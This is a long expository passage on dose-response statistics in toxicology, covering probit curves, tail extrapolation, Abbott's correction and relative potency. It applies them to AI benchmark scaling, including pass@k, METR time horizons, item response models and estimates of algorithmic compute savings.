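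For multiple-choice questions, researchers can read a model's chance of success from the probabilities it assigns to the answers, without repeating the question. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Item Response Scaling Laws* for 6,612 language model checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They fitted an item response model to the probability of the correct choice instead of a single right or wrong answer. In a bioassay, the corresponding measurement would be an individual beetle's probability of dying at a given dose, which nobody can observe.

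For answers that a model has to write out, researchers estimate the chance by sampling many times. If the model solves item j with probability p_j on each attempt, the share of N items it solves at least once in k attempts is, on average,

pass@k = (1/N) × Σ (1 − (1 − p_j)^k)

If p_j = 0.5 for every item, ten attempts leave only 0.1% of the items unsolved. Truong and colleagues describe a study by Brown and colleagues (2024) that found much slower gains, with −log(pass@k) falling roughly as a power of k on the benchmarks tested. They cite Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) for an explanation of the difference. The failure rate on any single item falls exponentially with k, but some items have success rates close to zero, and these slow the fall in the average failure rate.

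The normal model gives a simple example. If s and t are equal, then at the midpoint the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average share unsolved after k attempts is

∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1), from p = 0 to 1

Ten attempts leave 9% of the items unsolved and a hundred leave 1%. For large k, this is close to the power law that Brown and colleagues reported, with an exponent of 1. Any real gain from resampling is evidence against pure thresholds, because extra attempts would not help if the threshold were fixed. A gain this slow is also evidence that the benchmark's items are not equally hard.

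Truong and colleagues measured success rates for 12 language models on 120 questions from four benchmarks, with up to 2,500 samples per question. That many samples can distinguish a very hard question from an impossible one. If a model fails a question 2,500 times in a row, its success rate on that question is probably below about 0.12%, whereas after only five failures in a row it could still be as high as 45%. Both figures are upper ends of 95% confidence intervals.

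They then fitted the single-attempt success rate with the formula from item response theory and used the fitted rates to predict pass@k. They call the evidence for this use of the method preliminary. This puts both components in one model, since differences in item difficulty correspond to s and the chance of success on each attempt reflects t.

Many evaluations use far fewer repeats. In *GIM* (2026), Patel, Rezende and McClain calibrate a benchmark of 820 problems on 53 combinations of model and thinking level, a setting that controls how long the model can reason. They ran each problem five times in nearly every case and averaged the results before fitting an item response model. Averaging makes the score more stable but hides how much the runs differed. Because many GIM problems give partial credit, an average of 0.6 could mean full marks in three runs out of five and none in the other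 two, or 60% of the marks in every run. Only the first would be evidence that a model's result on the same problem varies by chance.

GIM also shows how a retest can make an item look more variable than it is. Five AI models judge the answers, and their leniency differs by up to 8.2 percentage points, so an identical answer could get two different marks if researchers changed the judge between runs. Technical failures also cause false variation. At its highest thinking level, GPT-5.4 had a technical failure rate of 2.3%, which pulled its raw average below that of the next level down. Patel and colleagues treat such failures as missing results, as a toxicologist would leave out an insect that never received the spray.

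Nguyen and Fithian compared repeated runs on longer tasks, and the results pointed to lasting differences in difficulty. The results are also compatible with a good deal of chance, since 17% of the sets of runs had mixed results.

### Sampling, wording and training seeds

Resampling a model's answer changes only the random draws. The question's wording and the trained model stay the same, so any effect they have on an item recurs in every attempt and looks like part of the item's difficulty.

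Wording is the easier of the two to vary. A model might solve a problem nearly every time in one phrasing and rarely in another. Researchers who try only one phrasing would record a threshold that partly reflects the phrasing. They can measure the effect of phrasing by writing several versions of each item and sampling each version many times. If success rates differ between versions by more than sampling error, the wording matters.

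Retesting a model at a different thinking level changes the dose. In several model families that Patel and colleagues tested, ability rose by about 0.6 to 0.9 logits between the lowest and highest levels. A model that solved a typical item half the time at the lowest level would solve it roughly 65% to 71% of the time at the highest. Someone who mixed thinking levels in a retest would mistake this effect for chance.

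The training seed is a number that determines the random choices made during training, such as the model's starting values and the order of the training data. Two models with the same design, data and compute but different seeds may solve different items. Suppose one solves a certain item in 90 of 100 attempts and the other in 10. Sampling error cannot explain so large a gap, and each model gets nearly the same result from one attempt to the next. But someone who knew only how much compute went into a new model of this kind would give it about a 50% chance of solving the item.

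If the influences are independent, their variances add, as s² and t² do. Suppose that, out of a total variance of 1, lasting differences in item difficulty contribute 0.36, training seeds 0.24, wording 0.15 and sampling 0.25. These invented numbers illustrate how the answer depends on what changes between tests. In every row, a model at the midpoint solves half the items in any one test.

| What changes between the two tests | Repeatability | Solved both times |
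|---|---|---|
| Random draws only | 0.75 | 38% |
| Random draws and wording | 0.60 | 35% |
| Random draws, wording and training seed | 0.36 | 31% |

Someone who only resampled would put the share of lasting differences at 75%, over twice the share due to the items themselves. The example assumes that each seed or wording affects each item separately. A seed that made a model better or worse at many items would also correlate the results on those items.

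The same distinction applies to Lawley's intelligence test, in which the gradual slope of each item's curve outweighed the differences in difficulty between items. Each child attempted each item only once. A child who knew an unusual word would probably have known it a week later too, though other children of the same overall ability did not. Part of the gradual slope may therefore reflect lasting differences between children of equal ability rather than luck on the day. Similarly, two language models of equal ability may each reliably solve items that the other reliably fails.

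Which variation counts as chance therefore depends on the purpose. For a company that uses one finished model, the training seed is fixed, and only wording and sampling vary between requests. For a developer who wants to predict the next model's score on an item from its compute, the seed is also a source of chance. To measure its effect, the developer would have to train several models that differ only in their seeds, sample each repeatedly on the same items, and compare their success rates. Each additional seed requires another training run, which is affordable for small models but very expensive for the largest ones. When a benchmark curve is based on one model at each level of compute, variation between seeds adds to the curve's width, and further sampling from the same models cannot separate that variation from differences in item difficulty.

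## What the curve says about very low and very high scores

People who use dose-response curves often care more about the ends than the middle. Finney remarks that an insecticide user is likely to be more interested in the LD99, the dose that kills 99% of the insects, than in the LD50. A company that hands work to an AI agent may likewise want to know which tasks the agent completes 99 times in 100. A fitted curve gives an estimate for any percentage, but the estimates near 0% and 100% are far less certain than the one at 50%.

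### Why the midpoint is easier to find

Suppose an experimenter gives 100 insects a dose that kills half of them on average, and gives another 100 a dose that kills 99%. The standard error of the percentage killed is 5 points at the lower dose and 1 point at the higher one, but the lower dose is still more useful for locating the curve. Near 50%, an error of 5 points changes the probit by 0.13. Near 99%, an error of 1 point downwards changes it by 0.27, and an error of 1 point upwards makes it infinite. Probit analysis therefore gives the most weight to batches near a 50% kill, about 0.64 per insect, compared with 0.22 at 95% and 0.07 at 99%.

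Distance from the tested doses adds to the uncertainty. Finney's formula for the variance of an estimated log dose x is

variance = (1/b²) × [1/W + (x − x̄)²/S]

Here b is the slope of the probit line, W is the total weight of all the insects, x̄ is the weighted average of the log doses tested, and S is the weighted sum of squared distances from that average. The last term is tiny near the centre of the data and grows with the square of the distance from it, because an error in the slope moves the line more the farther you are from the centre.

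For the aphids sprayed with rotenone, the standard error of the log dose is 0.023 at the ED50 and 0.041 at the dose that affects 90%, and the same formula gives 0.069 at the dose that affects 99%. The corresponding 95% intervals are 4.4 to 5.4 mg per litre at 50%, 8.4 to 12.1 at 90%, and about 14 to 25 at 99%. The strongest spray in the experiment was 10.2 mg per litre, so the entire 99% dose interval is above the tested range.

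These intervals also assume that log tolerances follow a normal distribution exactly. Finney warned that a slight bend in the true probit line could make an extrapolated ED99 "grossly misleading". He advised testing doses on both sides of the ED90 to estimate it, and he recommended a method that M. S. Bartlett had proposed in 1946. The experimenter tests subjects one at a time at a high dose and stops after a fixed number have survived. With ten survivors, the estimated survival rate has a standard error of about 30% of its value, whether the true rate is 10% or 1%. At a dose that kills 99%, however, it takes about 1,000 insects to find ten survivors. Finney did not expect the method to become popular for spraying insects, but he thought it suited destructive tests of industrial products, which factories already do one at a time.

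A modest error in the estimated midpoint of a steep curve can produce a large error near the end. The National Research Council's *Review of Acute Human-Toxicity Estimates for Selected Chemical-Warfare Agents* (1997) gives an example with a slope of 5 probits per tenfold change in exposure. If the estimated median effective exposure is twice the true one, an exposure that planners expect to harm 5% of soldiers will harm 44%. The reviewers thought errors of this size were common in the available data. If the midpoint is right but the slope is estimated as 7 when it is really 5, the expected 5% becomes 12%. The reviewers also considered the estimated slope more likely to be too steep than too shallow, because inbred laboratory animals vary less than soldiers on a battlefield.

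### How quickly the curves diverge

The normal and logistic curves, which nearly coincide in the middle, separate rapidly in the tails. With the same scaling as before, they give these response rates:

| Standard deviations below the midpoint | Normal curve | Logistic curve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 165 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 900 | 35 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 4,900 | 710 |

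In its tail, the logistic curve falls by a nearly constant factor of 5.5 for each additional standard deviation. The normal curve falls by a growing factor, which is 43 between three and four standard deviations and 110 between four and five.

The aphid experiment cannot show which model's tail is right. The probit, the logit and the four-hit model with identical aphids all fit its five batches, 243 insects in total, acceptably. All three put the concentration that affects 10% of aphids between 2.3 and 2.4 mg per litre. But for the concentration that affects one aphid in a million, the probit gives 0.35 mg per litre, the logit 0.05 and the four-hit model 0.09, so the highest estimate is nearly seven times the lowest.

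A large enough experiment could distinguish the curves at four standard deviations. Among 3,000 animals, the logistic implies about three deaths and the normal curve most likely none. But at such low rates, a few deaths from an unrelated cause would look like the logistic's thicker tail.

### Safe doses of carcinogens

Toxicologists faced this problem when they tried to set limits for substances that cause cancer. A risk of one in a million matters if millions of people eat the substance, but a mouse experiment of practical size can directly establish only risks of about 1% or more. Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, proposed a rule for extrapolating from measurable risks to much smaller ones. They defined "virtual safety" as a risk of no more than one in 100 million.

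Nobody could demonstrate such a risk directly, because doing so with 99% assurance would take about 460 million mice without a single tumour. Mantel and Bryan added that a very large study may defeat its own purpose, because some animals would almost certainly develop unusual illnesses and the investigators would have to admit that the drug might be the cause.

Their rule works as follows for a dose that produced no tumours in 100 mice:

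1. Find the highest risk that is still compatible with this result. If the risk is P, the chance of seeing no tumours is (1 − P)^100. Setting this to 1% gives P = 4.5%.
2. Convert both risks to distances on the normal curve. A risk of 4.5% lies 1.695 standard deviations below the midpoint, and a risk of one in 100 million lies 5.612 below. The difference is 3.917.
3. Assume that each tenfold cut in the dose lowers the probit by only 1. The dose must then fall by a factor of 10^3.917, or about 8,300.

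A company that tests more animals is allowed a higher dose. If none of 1,000 mice developed tumours, the permitted dose would be 1/1,000 of the tested dose, compared with only 1/190,000 if none of ten mice did. If ten out of 100 mice developed tumours, it would be 1/55,000.

Mantel and Bryan deliberately chose a shallow slope of 1. They reported slopes of 10 to 50 for ordinary poisons and about 3 for antibiotics. They did not want to use the slope from the experiment, partly because inbred mice are so alike that, by the threshold explanation, their curve would be steeper than that of a mixed human population. Also, no one could check whether the same slope held below the tested doses. Their regulatory rule requires only that the true curve fall, on average, by at least one probit for each tenfold reduction in dose, so the probit line need not be straight.

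Even that assumption may be too optimistic. Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976) showed that if a chemical adds to a process that is already causing some cancers, then under almost any model the extra risk is proportional to the dose when the dose is low. To see why, suppose that the existing process is equivalent to a dose B of the chemical, and that F is the curve relating risk to total dose. A small further dose d adds a risk of

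F(B + d) − F(B) ≈ F′(B) × d

where F′(B) is the slope of the curve at B. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so its shape elsewhere hardly matters.

On a straight line, where risk is proportional to dose, cutting a risk from 4.5% to one in 100 million would take a 4.5-million-fold reduction in dose, compared with the 8,300-fold reduction in the example. At Mantel and Bryan's "safe" dose, the risk would be about five in a million, over 500 times what they intended to allow. This possibility is easy to miss on the probit curve because the curve is almost flat near zero.

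Weil (1972) rejected statistical extrapolation altogether. He found even the LD35 hard to predict accurately, although it is close to the midpoint. He preferred to divide an observed dose by a fixed safety factor, for example dividing the lowest dose that had caused cancer by 5,000. This method doesn't require assuming a curve, but it doesn't estimate the remaining risk.

For effects other than cancer, regulators already used safety factors. They took the no-observed-effect level, which is the highest tested dose without a detectable effect, and usually divided it by 100 to set a limit on daily intake. Crump (1984) objected in *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes* that this method rewards small experiments. If treated rats average 3.3 g more liver fat than untreated ones, with a standard deviation of 10 g, the difference is significant at the 1% level with 100 rats in each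 group. With 25 in each group, it is not significant even at the 10% level, so the company with the smaller study may get the higher limit.

Crump proposed starting from a "benchmark dose" instead, where "benchmark" means a reference point and is unrelated to AI benchmarks. The toxicologist fits a curve, finds the dose that raises the response by a small but measurable amount, between 1% and 10%, and uses the lower confidence limit of that dose as the benchmark dose. The regulator then applies a safety factor. A larger experiment tends to narrow the confidence interval, which raises the benchmark dose.

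Crump's examples show why he stopped at measurable responses. One data set came from 136 rat fetuses whose mothers had received TCDD, a highly toxic dioxin. He fitted four models, and all matched the numbers of intestinal abnormalities well. The table gives each model's best estimate of the dose, in micrograms per kilogram, for several levels of extra risk.

| Extra risk | One-hit with threshold | Polynomial with threshold | Weibull | Log-normal (probit) |
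|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 1 in a million | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.0016 | 0.020 |

At 10% extra risk the estimates differ by at most 13%, but at an extra risk of one in a million they differ by a factor of about 100. Some of that gap arises because two of the models include a dose below which the chemical has no effect. The two models without such a dose, the Weibull and the log-normal, still differ by a factor of 12. Crump therefore did not recommend using these curves to estimate risks at low doses. To get down to lower doses he relied on a safety factor, which he admitted was largely arbitrary.

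### Natural deaths and lucky guesses

Near the bottom of a curve, many of the responses may have nothing to do with the dose. Some insects die during an experiment without any poison. If a share C would die anyway, and the poison independently kills a share P of the rest, then the total death rate is

P′ = C + P × (1 − C)

and the share killed by the poison is

P = (P′ − C) / (1 − C)

Entomologists call this Abbott's formula, after W. S. Abbott's 1925 paper, although Finney notes that Tattersfield and Morris had used it a year earlier. Crump's extra risk has the same form, with the response rate of untreated animals as C. Mantel and Bryan also used the formula to allow for tumours in untreated mice.

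In one of Finney's examples, grain beetles were sprayed with extracts of derris root. Of the 129 beetles sprayed without the extract, 21 were affected, and he took C to be 17%. At the weakest concentration of one root, 46% of the beetles were affected, which the correction reduces to 35%. At a much stronger concentration, the correction only reduces the figure from 99.2% to 99.0%.

On a multiple-choice test, guessing plays the part of natural mortality. With four options, a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. A score of 40% therefore becomes

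(0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20

or 20%. It is tempting to read this as the share of items whose answers the model knows, but partial knowledge can produce the same score. A model that knows no answer outright, but can rule out two of the four options on 60% of the items, would also get 40%.

The correction restores the scale of the curve but not the information that guessing destroys. Finney's formula for the weight of each observation becomes

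z² / [(1 − P) × (P + C/(1 − C))]

where z is the height of the normal curve at P. Compared with a test on which nobody can guess, each item on a four-choice test carries 74% as much information when the corrected score is 95%, 60% as much when it is 50%, and only 13% as much when it is 5%. A developer who wants to compare weak models would therefore learn much more per item from questions with open answers.

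The same reasoning extends to insects that no dose can kill. If L is the response rate at zero dose and U is the highest rate that any dose can reach, then

P = (P′ − L) / (U − L)

Benchmark items with faulty answer keys have a similar effect. Suppose that 5% of the items on the four-choice test have a wrong option marked as correct. A model that gives the true answer to every item scores 95%, and guessing still yields 25%. Correcting a raw score of 40% for both limits gives 0.15/0.70, or 21%, close to the 20% obtained without the ceiling.

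The ceiling matters much more for strong models. A raw score of 94% corresponds to 92% after correcting only for guessing, but to nearly 99% after also allowing for the faulty items. Someone unaware of the faults would see scores level off just below 95% and might conclude that the last items are extremely hard. The floor is usually known from the number of options, but someone has to check the items to find the ceiling.

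Ho and colleagues mention both limits in a footnote, but their basic formula runs from 0% to 100%, and it defines a benchmark's difficulty as the capability that gives a score of 50%. On a four-choice benchmark, random guessing gives 25%, so a score of 50% is only a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The estimated difficulty is therefore lower than it would be for the same questions with open answers.

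### Benchmarks that are still too hard

On new benchmarks, even the best models can score close to zero. All the data then lie on the flat lower part of the curve, so estimating the midpoint requires extrapolation. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, and they report much larger uncertainties for them.

Leaving a small floor uncorrected could push the estimated midpoint upwards. Suppose, as an invented example, that GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60 on their scale, scores 2% on a new benchmark, and GPT-5, with 2.65, scores 10%. A logistic curve through these two scores has a slope of 1.6 and reaches 50% at a capability of 4.0. Now suppose that a model without the relevant skills would get 1.5% of the items right by luck. Abbott's formula reduces the scores to 0.5% and 8.6%. The slope then rises to 2.8, and the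 midpoint falls to 3.5.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the uncorrected curve predicts a score of 50% about two and a half years after GPT-5, and the corrected curve predicts it after about one and a half. The curves differ because lucky answers affect the weaker model's score most, which makes the rise between the two models look more gradual than it is. One model with a score near 50% would show which curve is right far better than many more models with scores near 2%.

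### Time horizons at high reliability

METR's 50% time horizon, the counterpart of an ED50, is one point on a fitted logistic curve. To find the task length for any other success rate p, METR uses the same curve:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. For p = 80%, the factor in brackets is 1/4. For p = 99%, it is 1/99.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists estimates from its original set of tasks, which cover models up to November 2025, separately from those made with a larger set. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two figures imply a slope of 0.58, which the formula converts to a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. A normal curve through the same two points gives 25 seconds, and a Weibull curve gives between 2 and 3 seconds. A constant hazard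 has no separate slope, so it can match only the 50% figure, and it would give about four minutes.

None of these numbers is a good estimate of how long a task Claude Opus 4.5 can do with 99% reliability. The 80% figure also depends on the logistic fit, and fitting a normal curve to the original results would give a somewhat different 80% horizon. In the discussion of the LessWrong forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, one participant suggested that even 80% horizons are driven largely by prior assumptions.

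METR's March 2026 post on modelling assumptions shows how results at one end of the curve can distort the rest. AI agents sometimes fail very easy tasks. If a steep curve gives a task a 99.9% chance of success, one failure multiplies the likelihood of that curve by 0.001. If a shallower curve gives the task a 98% chance, the same failure multiplies its likelihood by 0.02, a smaller penalty. A few such failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and, for the strongest models, raises the 50% horizon.

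To test this, METR took the data for Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring model it had tested at the time, and counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. But the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

One remedy is Abbott's formula, which toxicologists use to correct for natural mortality. METR tried multiplying the predicted chance of success by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has a predicted failure rate of at least 0.5%. This is equivalent to applying Abbott's formula to failures with C = 0.005. METR chose the figure with research on human reliability in mind, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts. An agent that failed trivial tasks more than once in 100 attempts would have no 99%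 horizon, because it could not reach 99% success on tasks of any length.

METR also tried several other curves. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic with one slope for all models best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently added more noise than information, so those slopes are a poor basis for extrapolating any one model's curve to 99%.

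For the strongest models, even the midpoint is near the edge of the data. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the larger set of 228 tasks, of which 31 take humans eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. On the original tasks, the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimated midpoint, and the larger set reduced this to 2.3 times. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the plot's data took one to four hours, the range that contained the midpoints of the leading 2025 models.

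A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. When METR left out the public tasks, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had scored high on a few research-engineering tasks among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores were legitimate.

Errors in the task lengths matter at this end too. METR calculated that about 80% of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, because a task is more likely to be among the longest if its length was overestimated. One adjustment for such errors cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR stressed that the adjustment is very uncertain. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), had already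 cautioned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

An evaluator can measure 99% reliability on short tasks instead of extrapolating from long ones. About 300 attempts without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is above 99%. METR typically runs each task eight times, and eight successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%. Pooling 40 tasks of similar length would give 320 attempts, but repeated runs on one task tend to have the same result, so the pooled attempts would provide less information about other tasks than single attempts at 320 different tasks. Bartlett's method suits this work better than it suited experiments on insects, because an evaluator can easily keep running an agent on new tasks until it has failed ten times.

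## Whether training compute is a dose

An AI researcher who claims that this year's training methods need only a sixth of last year's compute is comparing equally effective doses, as toxicologists do when they measure the relative potency of two poisons. A single ratio exists only if the dose-response lines are parallel, and an experimenter can check this only by giving each preparation at several doses. AI developers rarely run the equivalent test, which would be to train models with each method at several levels of compute.

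### Relative potency and parallel lines

Toxicologists seldom rely on an ED50 measured on its own, because a stock of insects may be hardier one week than the next. In one series of tests that Finney analysed, the poisons were on average 60% more potent on the last occasion than on the first. Experimenters therefore test a new preparation alongside a standard one under the same conditions. The potency of each may drift, but the ratio between the two usually stays fairly constant.

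Suppose both preparations give straight probit lines with the same slope b, and the logarithms of their ED50s are m₁ and m₂:

probit₁ = 5 + b(x − m₁)

probit₂ = 5 + b(x − m₂)

At any level of kill, the log dose required is m₂ − m₁ larger for the second preparation than for the first. This horizontal gap between the lines is the logarithm of the potency ratio, so the first preparation is 10^(m₂ − m₁) times as potent as the second.

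The aphid experiment with rotenone also included a concentrate of deguelin, a related insecticide. Finney fitted both with a shared slope of 3.89 and obtained ED50s of 4.84 mg per litre for rotenone and 13.04 for the concentrate. Their logarithms differ by 0.431, which makes rotenone 2.70 times as potent, with 95% limits of 2.26 and 3.21.

To test whether lines are parallel, a statistician fits them twice, first with a separate slope for each preparation and then with one slope for all. The shared slope always fits slightly worse, which raises chi-square. If the true slopes are equal, chi-square should rise by about 1 on average for each separate slope given up.

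The aphid experiment also tested a mixture of the two preparations. Fitted separately, the slopes were 4.18 for rotenone, 3.60 for the deguelin concentrate and 3.85 for the mixture. Using one slope for all three raised chi-square by only 0.75, and chance alone would produce a larger rise about 69% of the time. However, Finney had already left out three weak doses whose results fell well away from any set of parallel lines. The test also does not rule out a moderate difference in slope. With separate slopes, rotenone would be 2.3 times as potent as the concentrate at a 10% kill and 2.9 times as potent at 90%.

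Ratios also allow comparisons between preparations that nobody tested together. Two of Finney's derris roots never appeared in the same test, but other tests linked them through two further roots. Adding and subtracting the log ratios along this chain gives the first root a potency about 1.5 times that of the second. Ho and colleagues similarly compare AI models that share no benchmark by linking them through other models and benchmarks.

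### When the slopes differ

Suppose poison A has an ED50 of 20 mg and a slope of 4, and poison B has an ED50 of 40 mg and a slope of 2.

| Kill | Dose of A (mg) | Dose of B (mg) | Dose of B divided by dose of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 6.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| 16% | 11.2 | 12.6 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 84% | 36 | 126 | 3.6 |
| 97.7% | 63 | 400 | 6.3 |

A is twice as potent as B at the ED50, but killing nearly all the insects takes more than six times as much B as A. The lines cross at a kill of about 11%, and below that B is the stronger poison. A potency ratio therefore applies only at the level of kill for which it is calculated. Finney thought that relative potency might cease to have much useful meaning for two substances that act in entirely different ways.

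He also warned against testing the standard at several doses and the new preparation at only one. A single dose gives no slope, so the experimenter has to assume that the new preparation's line is parallel to the standard's.

### Yearly savings in compute

Ho and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress, meaning the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. They use the formula

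C = k ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP, k is the capability gained for each unit of log compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Combining this with their formula for benchmark scores gives

logit of score = αk × [ln F − (D − b)/k]

where α is the benchmark's slope and D its difficulty. The S-curve of scores against log compute therefore has a slope of αk, and a model reaches 50% when ln F = (D − b)/k. If b rises by Δb over a year and k stays the same, the curve for every benchmark shifts left by Δb/k. The same capability then needs less compute by a factor of

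exp(Δb/k)

This factor is a relative potency, with training recipes in the place of poisons.

Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Models within a family share algorithms and data, so differences between them should mostly reflect compute. They then used k to calculate b for other models and measured how fast b rose among the most capable ones. They left out distilled models, which learn from the output of other models and so benefit from compute that their own FLOP count omits.

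| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly saving in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

With an average k of 0.168 and a yearly rise in b of 0.297, the central estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. The full range of estimates runs from a factor of 1, meaning no saving, to 50. Tracking the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, gives a central estimate of 9.

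The estimate is so uncertain mainly because k affects it twice. With a lower k, more of the observed progress is attributed to b, and dividing b by the lower k increases the exponent further. Using the Llama 3.1 slope instead of the Llama 2 slope lowers k by 40% and makes the saving five times as large. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

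They also assume that k stays constant over time, which means assuming parallel lines. They acknowledge that better algorithms might change k, so that the saving at 10²⁵ FLOP could differ from the saving at 10²¹, and that they lack the data to test this in detail. The Llama families show how much this could matter. If Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 really have slopes of 0.20 and 0.12, the newer recipe's advantage would shrink by a factor of 2.5 with every tenfold increase in compute. If it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 at 10²³ FLOP, it would reduce it by a factor of 8 at 10²⁴ and about 3 at 10²⁵. With only four models in each family, this difference in slope may be mostly noise.

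For most of the leading models, nobody outside the developer has models of several sizes trained with the same recipe. Ho and colleagues have one data point for each of these recipes and use the slope from Llama. Finney advised against this single-dose design, which cannot be used to test whether the newer lines are parallel to the older ones.

### Doses that nobody assigned

An experimenter decides how much poison each batch of insects gets and keeps everything else the same. AI developers usually increase compute while also improving their data and training methods, so the effects are hard to separate. The central estimates above show how large the resulting error could be.

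If better algorithms account for 0.30 of the 0.55 units of capability that the best models gain each year, compute contributes the other 0.25, which at a k of 0.168 means about 4.4 times as much compute each year. Someone who plotted the best models against log compute would then get a line with a slope of 0.37, more than twice the true k. They would expect ten times as much compute to add 0.85 units, when scaling up an existing recipe would add only 0.39. They would also see no sign of algorithmic progress, because every model would lie on the line. A toxicologist who used a more potent batch of insecticide for each higher dose would overestimate the effect of dose in the same way.

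Separating the effect of compute from the effect of the recipe requires some models in which only one of them changed, such as an old recipe with far more compute or a new recipe with as little compute as the old models had. Adding more models in which both changed doesn't help. Developers have little commercial reason to train the models that would. They also tend to give the most compute to recipes that did well in small trials, as if an experimenter gave the best preparations at the largest doses.

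Release date is an even weaker stand-in for dose. Time alone does nothing to a model, and a year may bring more compute, better data, new methods or all of them. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025 and GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, a month later. Yet on Ho and colleagues' scale, o3-mini in its "high" setting scores 2.29 and GPT-4.5 only 2.09.

The effect of a year on capability may also change. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the capability of the best models over time and found a break in April 2024, with the rate rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The evidence for the break is weak, because the same method produced an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But if the break is real, a forecast based on dates before 2024 would have used a slope about half as steep as the later one.

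### What a count of FLOP leaves out

Toxicologists who work with gases have long had to combine two quantities into one dose, the concentration of the gas and the time an animal breathes it. In the early 1900s the German chemist Fritz Haber proposed that the effect depends only on their product:

concentration × time = constant for a given effect

By Haber's rule, ten minutes at 100 mg per cubic metre does the same harm as 100 minutes at 10 mg. Haber knew this was not always true. A gas that the body removes quickly may never build up to a harmful level at low concentrations, however long the exposure lasts.

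A more general formula treats concentration and time as separate doses:

probit = a + b₁ log(concentration) + b₂ log(time)

Haber's rule is the special case in which b₁ and b₂ are equal. If b₁ is larger, a short exposure to a high concentration of gas is more harmful than a long exposure to a low concentration, even when the product of concentration and time is the same. Finney calls the general form a probit plane, and one of his examples varies both the concentration of hydrocyanic acid and the exposure time of grain weevils. Bliss proposed a more complicated relationship in 1940, with two straight segments on logarithmic scales.

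Training compute is also a product. For a typical language model, it is roughly

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens uses about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and so does one with 100 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion. Anyone who treats FLOP as the dose assumes that the two models will be equally capable, just as Haber's rule treats concentration and time as interchangeable. This cannot hold in extreme cases. A model with a million parameters would stay weak however many tokens it was trained on. The rule works better in practice than it would in a planned experiment, because developers avoid combinations that they expect to waste compute.

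Compute also has different effects at different stages of training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful answers more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) for this stage, or 3.75% of the compute for its earlier training.

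In Ho and colleagues' formula, 3.75% more compute would add only about 0.006 units of capability, or four days of progress at the usual rate. Reinforcement learning improved the model's reasoning far more than that. In the formula, this improvement can appear only as a rise in b, so it would count as better algorithms even where it came from adding compute at a more productive stage.

The FLOP count also omits the compute a model uses when it answers. Raising the thinking level, as in the GIM benchmark discussed earlier, improves a model's results without further training.

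### A threshold for each item and recipe

Because training compute goes into the model rather than the benchmark item, the item's threshold depends on how the model turns compute into ability. The item response model of Truong and colleagues makes this explicit. They let ability rise in a straight line with log compute, with a slope a and intercept b that differ between models, and give item j a difficulty z_j. The chance of success on the item reaches 50% when

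ln FLOP = (z_j − b)/a

Only z_j belongs to the item. A better recipe lowers the threshold of every item, even though the questions are the same.

The recipe also affects how widely the thresholds appear to vary. The earlier example benchmark, with a slope of 4, had a spread of about 0.45 capability units. That corresponds to a factor of about 10 in compute when k is 0.20 and about 44 when k is 0.12. Researchers who measured the spread only in compute might conclude that the tasks were far more varied in the second case, even though the items were the same.

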